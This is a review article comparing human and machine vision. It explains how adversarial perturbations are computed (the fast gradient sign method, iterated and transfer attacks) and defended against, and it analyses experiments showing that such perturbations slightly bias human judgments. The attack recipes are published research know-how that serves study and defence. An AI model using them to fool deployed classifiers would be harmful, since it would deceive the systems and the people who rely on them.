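# Human and machine vision: where they agree, where they differ, and what aligning them would require

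## How people and networks recognise images, and what an adversarial perturbation is

Research comparing human and machine vision draws on psychology, neuroscience and machine learning. Researchers take a task that both people and computers can do, usually naming the main object in a photograph, and try to find out whether they do it in similar ways. The computers run artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of these connections (the weights) until the program mostly gives the right labels. These networks now name objects in ordinary photographs so well that some vision scientists treat them as models of human sight.

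A matching label is weak evidence that a person and a network recognise an image in the same way. A person may say "elephant" because of the trunk, and a network may output "elephant" because of wrinkled grey texture, but on an ordinary photograph nobody could tell the difference from the label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave striking evidence of a mismatch by showing that networks could give absurd labels to photographs that had been changed so slightly that people could hardly see it. Such changes are called adversarial perturbations, and much of the later work comparing human and machine vision starts from them.

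### From the eye to the temporal lobe

The human eye samples a scene unevenly. The fovea, a pit 1 to 1.5 millimetres wide near the middle of the retina, has the densest packing of cones, the receptors for colour and daylight. Its central part makes up 0.01% of the retina's area yet maps to 8–10% of the visual cortex, according to *Patterning and Development of Photoreceptors in the Human Retina*. Detail falls off fast outside the fovea. For the young adults tested in *Visual acuity and stereopsis across the parafoveal and perifoveal retina*, a symbol 15° from the centre of gaze had to be about eight times as large as one at 2.5°. People rarely notice this because their eyes jump to a new point every 200–250 milliseconds.

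The signal passes from the retina through a relay deep in the brain to the visual cortex, then along the ventral stream, a chain of areas running from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Neurons in V1 respond to short edges at a particular angle. Some neurons in V4 respond to the curvature of an object's outline, and IT neurons respond to more complex shapes, as *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* sets out. Activity in IT depends on which object is present and tolerates changes in its position, size, pose and background. People and macaques can recognise objects despite such changes in pictures shown for less than 100 milliseconds. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* calls this recognition within a single glance "core visual object recognition", and most comparisons with networks concern this fast stage of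 vision.

Signals also travel backward and sideways, through recurrent connections. Every forward connection in the ventral stream has at least one recurrent connection running parallel to it, according to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*. Recurrent processing takes time. When something partly hides an object, the neurons selective for that object respond about 50–100 milliseconds later than usual, and a burst of high-contrast noise shown just after the picture (a backward mask) harms recognition of partly hidden objects more than of fully visible ones. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* treats both findings as evidence that recurrent processing matters here. Experimenters comparing people with a network that runs only forward therefore often use brief, masked pictures.

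### What a network computes

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 at each pixel, which makes 150,528 values in all.

A convolutional network slides small filters over this grid. Each filter computes a weighted sum of neighbouring values and responds strongly where the image matches its weights. Each later layer applies filters to the responses of the layer before, so its units depend on larger parts of the image. *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis* points out that this resembles the ventral stream without its feedback connections. A vision transformer, the other common design, cuts the image into square patches (often 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches at this size) and turns each patch into a list of numbers.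 Each layer then updates every patch's list by mixing in information from the other patches, in proportions computed afresh for each image, so opposite corners can affect each other from the first layer on. Both designs take in the whole image at once and at the same resolution, without a fovea.

The last layer gives one score z per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

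p(k | x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here x is the image and k is a class. The classifier outputs these probabilities, and its label is the class with the highest probability. The representation is the pattern of activity that stands for the image in the layers before a network's output, or across a population of neurons in a brain. Two networks can produce the same output from quite different representations.

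Networks' training data differ from human experience even more than their wiring differs from the brain's. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, learned from 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) recount in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that the correct label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses on 16.4% of new images, down from 25.8% for the previous year's best entry, and that later networks reduced this error rate to below 1%. Many newer networks learn from captioned images collected from the web. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that people learn in a moving, three-dimensional world that they can also hear and touch, whereas standard training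 sets consist of still pictures that a photographer chose and framed.

### Same answers, same errors, same organisation

The claim that a network "sees like a person" can mean at least three things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

A person and a network that each label 90 of 100 photographs correctly may fail on the same ten photographs or on ten entirely different ones. Wichmann and Geirhos use error consistency to measure agreement image by image, and they regard such agreement as a much stricter requirement than equal accuracy. Two unrelated observers who are each right 90% of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on about 82 images in 100 (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so only agreement beyond that level is informative.

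Even if a person and a network made identical errors, they might organise visual information differently. To study this, researchers record activity in the brain and in the network, then check whether images that produce similar activity in one also do so in the other. The degree of match is called representational alignment. A network could align closely with people and still label images differently, because its labels also depend on how its last layer converts activity into labels.

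Many experiments on human perception use forced choice, in which the observer must pick one of the given answers even when it feels like guessing. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, describe a typical trial, in which participants see two nearly identical pictures of a vase and choose which is more cat-like. Neither picture looks anything like a cat, and participants usually felt that their choice was arbitrary. If the difference between the pictures had no effect on them, they would choose each one half the time, so chance is 50% (with four options, it would be 25%). Perceptual bias is how far above chance people choose the picture altered toward the class in question. With enough answers, this method can detect influences too weak for anyone to report, so a reliable rate of 52% is not evidence that anyone saw a cat. Telling a true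 rate of 52% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 2,500 independent choices.

People disagree with one another as well. If eight people in ten call an animal a dog and two call it a wolf, no model can predict individual answers to that picture correctly more than 80% of the time. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could be expected to reach over a whole data set, given this disagreement. Researchers commonly estimate it by checking how well the answers of one half of the participants predict those of the other half. A model that scores 0.60 is close to the best possible result if the ceiling is 0.65, but well short of it if the ceiling is 0.95.

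### Computing a perturbation

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first adversarial examples for linear spam filters to 2004, and credits Szegedy and colleagues with coining the term and showing the effect in deep image networks. Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly so that it labelled each one "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary noise is far less harmful: on handwritten digits, noise that made the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

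Their method looked for the smallest change r that produces a chosen label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r in its allowed range

Here f(x) is the network's label for image x. The search was slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a faster approach, the fast gradient sign method, which most later attacks build on. It works as follows.

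1. Take the loss J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), which is large when the network gives class y a low probability.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓJ. This is a list with one number per pixel value, each stating how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. Training uses the same calculation to adjust weights; here the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. (One can also take the gradient of a class score z directly.)
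3. Keep only the sign of each number, and shift every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down accordingly.

With the true class as y, the image moves away from its correct label, toward whatever else is near. This is an untargeted attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

With some other class t that the attacker has picked, the sign flips and the image moves toward t. This is a targeted attack:

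x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

One gradient describes the network well only close to the starting image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many steps of a single level each, recomputed the gradient every time, and clipped any value that strayed more than ε from the original or left the range 0–255:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, t))), with α = 1

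Repeating the attack step makes a large difference. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), the Inception v3 network labelled 78.4% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. A one-step attack toward the least likely class, with ε = 2, cut that to 30.8%, and larger values of ε barely lowered it further. The iterated attack cut accuracy to 23.3% at ε = 2 and 1.8% at ε = 8.

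The letter ε stands for the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how one measures size. For a perturbation δ with one entry δᵢ per pixel value, the two usual limits are:

L∞ budget: the largest |δᵢ| is at most ε

L2 budget: √(Σᵢ δᵢ²) is at most ε

An L∞ budget of 2 allows every value in the image to change by up to two levels. In an image with 150,528 values, the L2 size of such a change can reach about 776 levels. An L2 budget of 776 would also allow nine values to change by the full 255 levels while the rest stay the same, which would look quite different. Neither measure tracks what people see. Kurakin and his co-authors went no higher than ε = 16 in their photographs because they judged that such changes look like slight noise, if people see them at all.

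### Why two levels can be enough

The arithmetic is easy to see in a linear classifier that computes a score s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b over the 150,528 values of an image and answers "cat" if s is positive and "vase" if it is negative. Suppose some weights are 0.0001 and the rest are −0.0001, and a photograph of a vase scores −10. The usual conversion to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), gives a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that the picture shows a cat.

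Suppose we now raise each value with a positive weight by two levels and lower each value with a negative weight by two (assuming they all stay between 0 and 255). Each change adds only 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002 to the score, but all 150,528 changes together add about 30. The score rises from −10 to +20, and the classifier labels the image "cat" with near certainty.

Random changes of two levels up or down mostly cancel, and would typically shift the score by about 0.08, some 390 times less. Goodfellow and colleagues give a general formula. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score can move by ε · m · n, which grows with the number of pixels while ε stays the same. They also tested the attack on a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though with only 784 pixels per image they used a much larger change, a quarter of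 the full range.

They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they too behave almost linearly near any given image. That claim has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it and found more bends in the network's response along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The example explains how tiny changes can accumulate, but researchers still dispute why deep networks are so exposed to them.

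### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on attacked images, and networks trained this way are called adversarially trained, or robust. Each training step perturbs the images against the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the perturbed images still get their correct labels. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote this as two nested problems. The outer problem is to choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over training images, of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where L is the loss and the maximum is taken over every δ within the budget. For the inner problem, finding that maximum, they used the iterated attack from a random starting point, which they called projected gradient descent. The strength of the inner attack is decisive. A network that Kurakin and his co-authors had trained on one-step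 attacks kept 74.5% accuracy against such attacks at ε = 8, but only 3.0% against iterated ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under a strong attack at ε = 8. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. In March 2025, NIST still described resistance without loss of accuracy as an open problem.

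### Transfer

All these formulas need the gradient, which requires full access to the network. Security researchers call an attack with this access a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and read the network's answers. The attacker can estimate the gradient from many such queries, or compute the perturbation on a different network and hope that it also works on the target, an effect known as transfer.

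A perturbation made to fool one network often fools others. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks with different numbers of layers, and between networks trained on separate halves of the same data. Digits altered to fool one small network caused 20.3% errors in a smaller one, which had made none when the same digits carried larger random noise. Digits altered to fool the smaller network caused only 6.6% errors in the larger one, so transfer need not be symmetric. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data, and recommends attacking several networks at once to raise the rate. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how an attacker can build a stand-in for an unknown classifier by querying it for labels and training on the replies. The stand-in need not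 be the same type of classifier. Adversarial training also weakens transferred attacks. The robust CIFAR-10 network kept 64.2% accuracy against perturbations computed on an independently trained robust copy of itself, and 86.0% against those from an ordinarily trained copy.

A human observer is an extreme black box. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels, and query methods that need hundreds of consistent answers about one picture are poorly suited to people, who get tired and change their minds. The adversarial pictures in these experiments are therefore computed on networks, often several together, and then shown to people. Veerabadran and colleagues found that the perturbations slightly influence people too, though they still see a pictured vase as a vase.

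## People shown subtle perturbations made to fool networks

Until 2018, machine-learning researchers generally assumed that perturbations computed on networks had no effect on people, although nobody had tested this thoroughly. That year, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, mostly at Google Brain, tested 38 people and reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the perturbations influenced people who saw each picture for a fraction of a second. In a 2023 paper, Veerabadran and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, tested well over a thousand more people without a time limit. These two papers contain most of the direct evidence on whether subtle perturbations from ordinary networks push human judgments in the same direction as network labels.

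### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten convolutional networks at once to improve transfer. In effect, they treated the human visual system as the eleventh. To combine the ten networks, they took the geometric mean of their probabilities:

P(y | x) ∝ exp( (1/10) Σₖ log pₖ(y | x) )

Here pₖ is the probability that network k gives to class y. One very low pₖ greatly lowers the mean, so a perturbation scores well only if it works on every network. The team ran the iterated attack on this combined probability. They also merged ImageNet's fine-grained classes, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", into six familiar ones, arranged in three pairs: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage.

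Each network received its images through a layer that imitated the eye's loss of detail away from the fovea, as described in a preprint of *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018). For each pixel, the layer calculates the angle between that pixel and the centre of the picture for a viewer at a known distance (61 cm in the experiment). It uses measurements from macaques to find the finest detail the eye can resolve at that angle, then takes the pixel's value from a copy of the picture blurred to that degree. The gradient passes through the blur, so the attack gains little from fine detail near the picture's edge, which a person looking at the centre could not see.

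Participants looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, saw a picture for 63 ms (71 ms in some sessions), then saw ten bursts of high-contrast noise, and pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". With unlimited time, people name such pictures almost perfectly, so a weak influence would not show in their answers. With only a glimpse, they make some errors even on unaltered pictures, so small changes in the error rate can be measured. The short exposure also limits the time for recurrent processing.

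The main comparison used pictures such as a cat perturbed toward "dog", or a dog toward "cat", at ε = 32, an eighth of the full pixel range. People could notice the perturbation on the screen, but with time to look they generally still saw the original subject. Each control used the same original picture with the perturbation flipped upside down, which preserves the strength and texture of the noise but destroys its match with the picture. Two networks outside the group of ten gave the target label to 57–89% of the adversarial pictures and to at most 1.5% of the flipped ones. People also made more errors on the adversarial pictures than on the flipped ones. The difference was clear for pets and for vegetables (p < 0.001 for each) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

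People could make extra errors without seeing anything dog-like. A perturbation might simply make a cat harder to recognise, and when the only choices are "cat" and "dog", every error is "dog". The team therefore added a condition in which both answers were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane with a perturbation toward "dog", now at ε = 40, and have to call it a cat or a dog. If the perturbation only made the aeroplane harder to recognise, people should choose "dog" half the time. Participants picked the perturbation's target significantly more often than that in all three pairs of classes. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables.

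This result rules out loss of image quality as the whole explanation, but the perturbations were large enough that an attack on ten networks can add things that people recognise. The preprint shows a picture of a cat that looks more like a dog as the number of attacked networks rises. Another altered picture of a cat strongly affects even people who look at it for a long time. Elsayed and colleagues left open whether that picture is now objectively a dog, in which case people who call it a dog are not mistaken.

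For most of the pictures, longer viewing made the true class obvious again. Slides for a September 2018 talk, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), include a picture of a spider that four of six people called a snake after a glimpse. None of the 13 people who had plenty of time called it a snake. The team suggested that recurrent processing and deliberate thought protect people who can keep looking. Results from one picture and 19 people cannot establish this, particularly because the 13 answered by email after the experiment, away from the laboratory screen.

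### The same data in the 2023 paper

Veerabadran and colleagues present this experiment again as their Experiment 1, so the agreement between the two papers is not a replication. They estimate that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbations than with the flipped ones (95% confidence interval). The 38 participants supplied 91 sets of answers because most worked on more than one pair of classes. The reported test seems to treat these sets as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

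The paper notes several limitations of its own experiment. The perturbation budget of 32 is well above the usual level in attacks on networks. The comparison with flipped perturbations also cannot show that the perturbations push people's answers toward the target class in particular, though the 2018 condition with two wrong answers partly addresses this.

The other objection is that an adversarial perturbation may obscure exactly the parts of a cat that distinguish it from a dog, whereas an upside-down copy of the perturbation falls on other parts of the picture. To check this, the researchers asked 50 other people to classify cats and dogs with no time limit. They still made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures, against 8.9% of those with the flipped copy. That gap should have closed if the perturbation affected only hurried perception. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that obscured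 detail may account for some of the original effect.

### Two versions of one photograph, with unlimited time

Experiments 2–4 do without glimpses and large perturbations by having people compare two altered versions of the same photograph, so the main object gives no reason to choose either one. Online participants saw two versions of a photograph of an omelette, for example, side by side for as long as they liked, and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Each person did 96 of these trials, with ε at 2, 4, 8 or 16, plus eight trials with an obvious answer, such as a cat beside a dog. The session ended for anyone who failed one of the obvious trials (two in Experiment 4), and the researchers did not analyse that person's answers.

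The researchers made the perturbations by attacking six networks together. At every step, they rotated, shrank and shifted the picture at random so that the result would still work for people viewing it at home on different screens and from different angles and distances. They kept the retina-like layer but could not detect a reliable benefit from it. The random transformations may have helped more, since perturbations that withstand such changes sometimes look more meaningful to people. However, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also reports recognisable features in perturbations made without these transformations.

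The three experiments differ in what the two pictures contain. The table uses "cat" as the class in the question and gives the perceptual bias averaged over all four budgets.

| Experiment | People | Picture that counts as the predicted answer | The other picture | Bias above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat, altered to raise the networks' "cat" score | The same cat, altered to lower that score | 3–5 points |
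| 3 | 396 | An omelette, altered toward "cat" | The same omelette with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 5–7 points |
| 4 | 389 | An omelette, altered toward "cat" | The same omelette, altered toward "truck" | 5–7 points |

Each experiment used four classes or pairs of classes, and the bias was reliably above chance in all twelve cases. It was stronger for some classes than for others, and it grew with ε.

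Experiment 2 asks the most natural question, because people can say which of two cats is more cat-like. It shows that the influence does not depend on time pressure or on a perturbation budget of 32. However, sharpening a picture makes the cat look more cat-like and blurring it does the opposite, so a person could follow the networks' preference just by choosing the clearer picture.

Experiment 3 rules out that possibility, because sharpening an omelette doesn't make it look more like a cat, and the picture contains no cat whose details a perturbation could hide. The mirrored control is also stricter than the upside-down one of 2018, because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. Visible distortion could still explain the choices. Two perturbations with identical statistics can differ in how much they stand out on a picture, and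 people asked a strange question might choose whichever omelette looks stranger. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this separately and found that the adversarial pictures did look more distorted than the mirrored ones. They also report that perceived distortion did not drive the choices in Experiment 3.

The design of Experiment 4 controls for distortion. The same two omelette pictures appear with the question of which is "more cat-like" in some blocks of trials and which is "more truck-like" in others. Anyone who always picks the more distorted picture, or the sharper one, gives the same answer to both questions and is right exactly half the time. Only answers that change with the question can lift the average above 50%. The researchers also evened out the number of ImageNet classes behind each word, since ImageNet has 120 kinds of dog and only seven kinds of bottle. These controls make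 Experiment 4 the paper's best evidence that the content of a small perturbation affects people's choices.

Experiment 4 still has two limits. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that asking which omelette looks more like a cat is close to nonsense, and that people may have interpreted the question in different ways. Also, every choice paired an animal with a manufactured object (sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock), so a faint hint of fur or straight edges would be enough to score above chance. The experiment therefore cannot show that a small perturbation toward "cat" makes people lean toward cats and away from dogs. Only the 2018 condition with two wrong answers, at ε = 40, tested classes as similar as cats and dogs.

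The instructions could also have mattered. Participants knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, and some may have tried to guess what the machine would choose. That would be hard at ε = 2, where the two pictures look almost identical, and easier at ε = 16.

Several other checks make an accidental result unlikely. The effect in Experiment 4 did not come from a handful of unusual pictures, and people showed no clear tendency to respond more to conspicuous perturbations, such as a texture across an empty sky. Shuffling the data eliminated the effects. People made few errors when naming single pictures at ε = 16, so the perturbations had not turned the pictures into something else. These checks don't show whether the influence was unconscious, which needs separate tests.

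### How large the influence is

At ε = 2 in Experiment 4, people chose the picture that matched the perturbation on 52% of trials. A neural network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3% of trials. If an observer follows the perturbation on some trials and guesses at random on the rest, a score of 52% means following it on 4% of trials, and 85.3% means about 71%.

The human figure is still statistically reliable. After correction for multiple tests, p was 0.002 or lower at ε = 2 in each of Experiments 2, 3 and 4. The 389 people in Experiment 4 each completed about 24 trials at ε = 2, giving more than 9,000 answers in total, and about 2,500 are enough to tell 52% from 50%.

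The paper's standardised effect sizes depend on the number of trials per person as well as the size of the bias, so the percentage of choices is easier to interpret. At ε = 2, Cohen's d, the average bias divided by its spread across people, was between 0.18 and 0.20, which researchers conventionally call small. Random guessing over 24 trials spreads people's scores by about 10 percentage points, so d would be about 0.2 if everyone had the same two-point bias. More trials per person would raise d without any change in what people saw. The same applies to partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation an effect accounts for, which was between 0.25 and 0.29 for all budgets together. Averaging over 96 trials removes much of the guessing noise and makes a small shift look substantial.

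Larger budgets biased people's choices more, but still not by much. If the bias in Experiment 4 averaged about six points over the four budgets and was two points at ε = 2, it must have averaged about seven over the other three. At that average, people would still have chosen against the direction of the perturbation on more than four trials in ten.

People and networks could both lean toward the predicted answer on average while responding to different pictures. For each pair of pictures, Veerabadran and colleagues therefore compared how strongly people leaned toward that answer with how strongly a network that was not used to make the perturbations did. The rank correlations were significant but weak: 0.13 in Experiment 2, 0.29 in Experiment 3 and 0.18 in Experiment 4.

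Noise in the human data must account for part of that weakness. The statistics imply 1,536 picture pairs per experiment, so each pair received only about 24 answers, and chance would shift its measured bias by about ten points either way. If the true bias varied between pairs with a standard deviation of five points, even a model that predicted the true values exactly would correlate with the measured ones at only about 0.44. The main text doesn't report a noise ceiling, the highest correlation possible given the noise, so it is hard to say how far below it the networks fell.

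The correlations may also overstate how closely the networks match people. The number of pairs matches four classes, four budgets and 96 pictures, which suggests that the analysis pooled all the budgets. A larger budget increases bias in people and normally strengthens an attack on a network too. Pooling would therefore produce some correlation even if, at any one budget, the photographs with the largest effect on people were entirely different from those with the largest effect on networks. Correlations within each budget, reported with a noise ceiling, would be more informative.

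### Transformers against convolutional networks

Veerabadran and colleagues also asked whether the kind of network matters. They made perturbations from two convolutional networks and, separately, from two vision transformers. All four networks were trained on the same large in-house collection of photographs and then on ImageNet. The two types were also almost equally accurate (86.3% for the convolutional model and 86.6% for the transformer), so neither training data nor accuracy can explain a difference in how their perturbations affect people.

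In a version of Experiment 4, people followed perturbations made to fool convolutional networks on 51.5% of trials and those made to fool transformers on 52.5%. Both rates were reliably above chance, but they did not differ reliably from each other (p = 0.062). Since transformers mix information across the whole image in a way that the visual cortex does not, Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that the agreement with people cannot come mainly from convolutional networks' resemblance to the brain.

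In Experiment 5, each of 396 people saw two versions of one photograph, both altered toward the same class at ε = 16. One was made using the convolutional networks and the other using the transformers. When asked which looked more like that class, people chose the transformer version on roughly 61% of trials, 10 to 13 points more often than chance. This was the largest bias in any of the pair experiments (Cohen's d = 0.91).

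Transformer perturbations tend to run along the outlines already in a photograph, so the researchers filtered each perturbation to suppress noise, applied a standard edge detector, and counted the edge elements. The transformer perturbations had significantly more of them. The difference in edge count between two pictures also weakly predicted which one people preferred, with a correlation of 0.16. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast that could explain the preference. The transformers also relied slightly more on shape. On pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, they had a shape bias of 46.9%, against 41.7% for the convolutional networks.

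Veerabadran and colleagues favour the interpretation that transformers represent images more as people do. Experiment 5 supports this less strongly than its large effect suggests, because it lacks the reversed question that made Experiment 4 convincing. If people treat any visible structure along an outline as a sign of whatever class the question names, they will prefer the transformer version whether the question names a cat, a bird or a bottle. In the version of Experiment 4 where this habit could not help, the transformers' advantage was one point and might have been zero. The two designs are not fully comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the preference in Experiment 5 could come from how the perturbations look on the picture, whatever class they aim at. Whether it does matters for Elsayed and Mozer's suggestion that human susceptibility could help to judge how well different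 architectures align with people.

### Why people respond so much less

Inattention explains little of the gap between people and networks. A participant who ignores the pictures will score 50%, which lowers the average. But people would have had to ignore the pictures on about 94% of trials to reduce a true rate of 85.3% to 52%, and almost none of them would then have passed the eight obvious trials. Veerabadran and colleagues call inattention a minor factor and point to four differences between people and the networks under attack.

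Networks learn from still photographs, and even millions of these are a poor substitute for the world in which people learn to see. Networks trained on larger collections resist attacks somewhat better. People also use vision for many things, whereas these networks only classify, and training a network on several tasks at once makes it harder to attack on each of them. The networks represent depth and separate objects only implicitly, if at all, and models that represent them explicitly tend to be more robust. Most classification networks process information in only one direction, from input to output, and several studies found that adding recurrent connections made networks more resistant to attack.

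These four suggestions are reasonable, but the evidence for them comes from changes to networks. It shows that richer data or recurrent connections can make a network less vulnerable, but not that they protect people. None of the five experiments isolates any of the four. The results do limit the case for recurrence. People still showed a bias with unlimited viewing in Experiments 2–4, although in 2018 it had seemed that time to look might remove the influence altogether. The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. Time allows a person to name the spider correctly, but the correct name doesn't help them choose between two pictures of the same spider.

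The comparison with a network at 85.3% may also exaggerate how resistant people are. Like people, that network was new to the attack, but it had presumably learned from similar photographs and the same kind of labels as the six networks that produced the perturbations, so it was more similar to them than people are. A low human score could therefore mean that the perturbations were poorly matched to human vision, and a better-matched set might affect people much more. The stronger effects of perturbations from adversarially trained networks give this some support.

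### Later work

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a direct replication or detailed critique of Experiments 2–5. The journal's *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) changed picture credits and references but not the results. The main findings on small perturbations therefore come from one research team, which tested paid online participants in North America and did not record their age or sex.

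*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), the nearest independent test, found that people's categories stayed highly stable under small perturbations from standard networks. This is consistent with Veerabadran and colleagues' finding of few naming errors at ε = 16. The paper did not test the bias they reported, which appears only when the object itself does not determine the answer.

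Two papers from 2025 address related questions. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether pictures had been altered, at budgets from 1 to 8. This tests whether people notice a perturbation, but not how it changes their answers about what a picture shows. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks at ε = 8 on a combination of classifiers that read a picture at several resolutions. Its authors looked at the pictures that fooled this system and judged that they "not infrequently" changed what people see as well. If controlled experiments confirmed this, the effect would be far stronger than a few percentage points in a forced choice, but the authors' impression of selected pictures is weak evidence. Veerabadran and colleagues have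 made their participants' answers public, so other researchers could calculate the missing noise ceiling and the correlations at each budget without collecting new data.

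## What is known about using visual signals below awareness

People who leaned toward the "cat" omelette at ε = 2 typically felt that they were choosing at random. Elsayed and Mozer explain this using psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. They say many experiments show that people use visual signals too weak for them to express confidence or awareness. Experiments with that result go back to 1884. Researchers dispute what these experiments show about awareness, because whether people report seeing something depends partly on how sure they want to be before saying so.

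### Thresholds, sensitivity and the response criterion

The objective threshold is the weakest stimulus at which an observer's forced choices beat chance. The subjective threshold is the weakest stimulus that the observer reports seeing, or answers about with any confidence. If the subjective threshold is higher, stimuli between the two will guide people's choices even though people deny seeing them. In *Can application and transfer of strategy be observed in low visibility condition?*, every volunteer denied consciously seeing the masked stimuli, but as a group they identified the stimuli better than chance when they had to choose. The researchers concluded that they could not strongly claim that the stimuli were unconscious.

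Signal detection theory explains their caution. It assumes that each look at a stimulus produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies randomly from one look to the next. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence with the stimulus and without it, measured in standard deviations of that random variation. An observer who has to say whether anything was there answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a level called the response criterion. If H is the rate of "yes" answers when the stimulus is present and F the rate when it is absent, then

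d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A stricter criterion lowers both H and F, and d′ stays the same.

Suppose that d′ is 1 and a cautious observer says "yes" only when the evidence is at least two standard deviations above its average for an empty screen. This observer will report a stimulus on 2% of empty trials and deny seeing 84% of the stimuli that do appear. With the same evidence, the observer would get 76% right in a forced choice between two options. This gap can arise without any unconscious perception, because the observer says "I saw nothing" whenever they are not sure enough to say "yes". This is known as the criterion problem.

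A forced choice between two pictures largely avoids the problem, because the observer only has to compare two amounts of evidence. The difference between two equally noisy values has a standard deviation √2 times as large as either one, so the sensitivity behind a proportion correct p is

d′ = √2 · z(p)

For people's score of 52% at ε = 2, this gives 1.414 × 0.050, or about 0.07. For the network that scored 85.3%, it gives 1.414 × 1.05, or about 1.5, which is 21 times as much.

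A d′ of 0.07 is very small. In *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli*, 35 participants had an average d′ of 3.74 for clearly visible stimuli and 0.05 for hidden ones. The researchers took 0.05 as evidence that participants had not consciously perceived the hidden stimuli, since it did not differ significantly from zero, though their Bayes factor favored a real effect slightly, if at all. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many laboratories would have treated the influence of adversarial perturbations at ε = 2 as no influence.

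### Correct answers given without confidence

The classic evidence concerns touch. In *On Small Differences in Sensation*, presented in 1884, Peirce and Jastrow investigated whether there is a smallest difference that people can perceive. If there is, people should judge smaller differences correctly only half the time, however many times they try. If errors instead come from many small random disturbances on the way to the brain, people should be right more than half the time in the long run, even when the difference is tiny.

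The two men tested each other. A balance with a kilogram in its pan pressed on the subject's fingertip with a quarter of that weight. The colour of a shuffled playing card determined whether the other man added a small weight and then removed it, or did the reverse. The subject, behind a screen, said which order he had felt and rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that he had no preference and "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

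| Subject | Weights added to the kilogram | Answers given with zero confidence | Share of these that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 15, 30 and 60 g | 706 of 1,125 | 62% |
| Jastrow | 15, 30 and 60 g | 1,123 of 1,975 | 70% |
| Jastrow | 5, 10 and 20 g | 1,560 of 1,675 | 67% |

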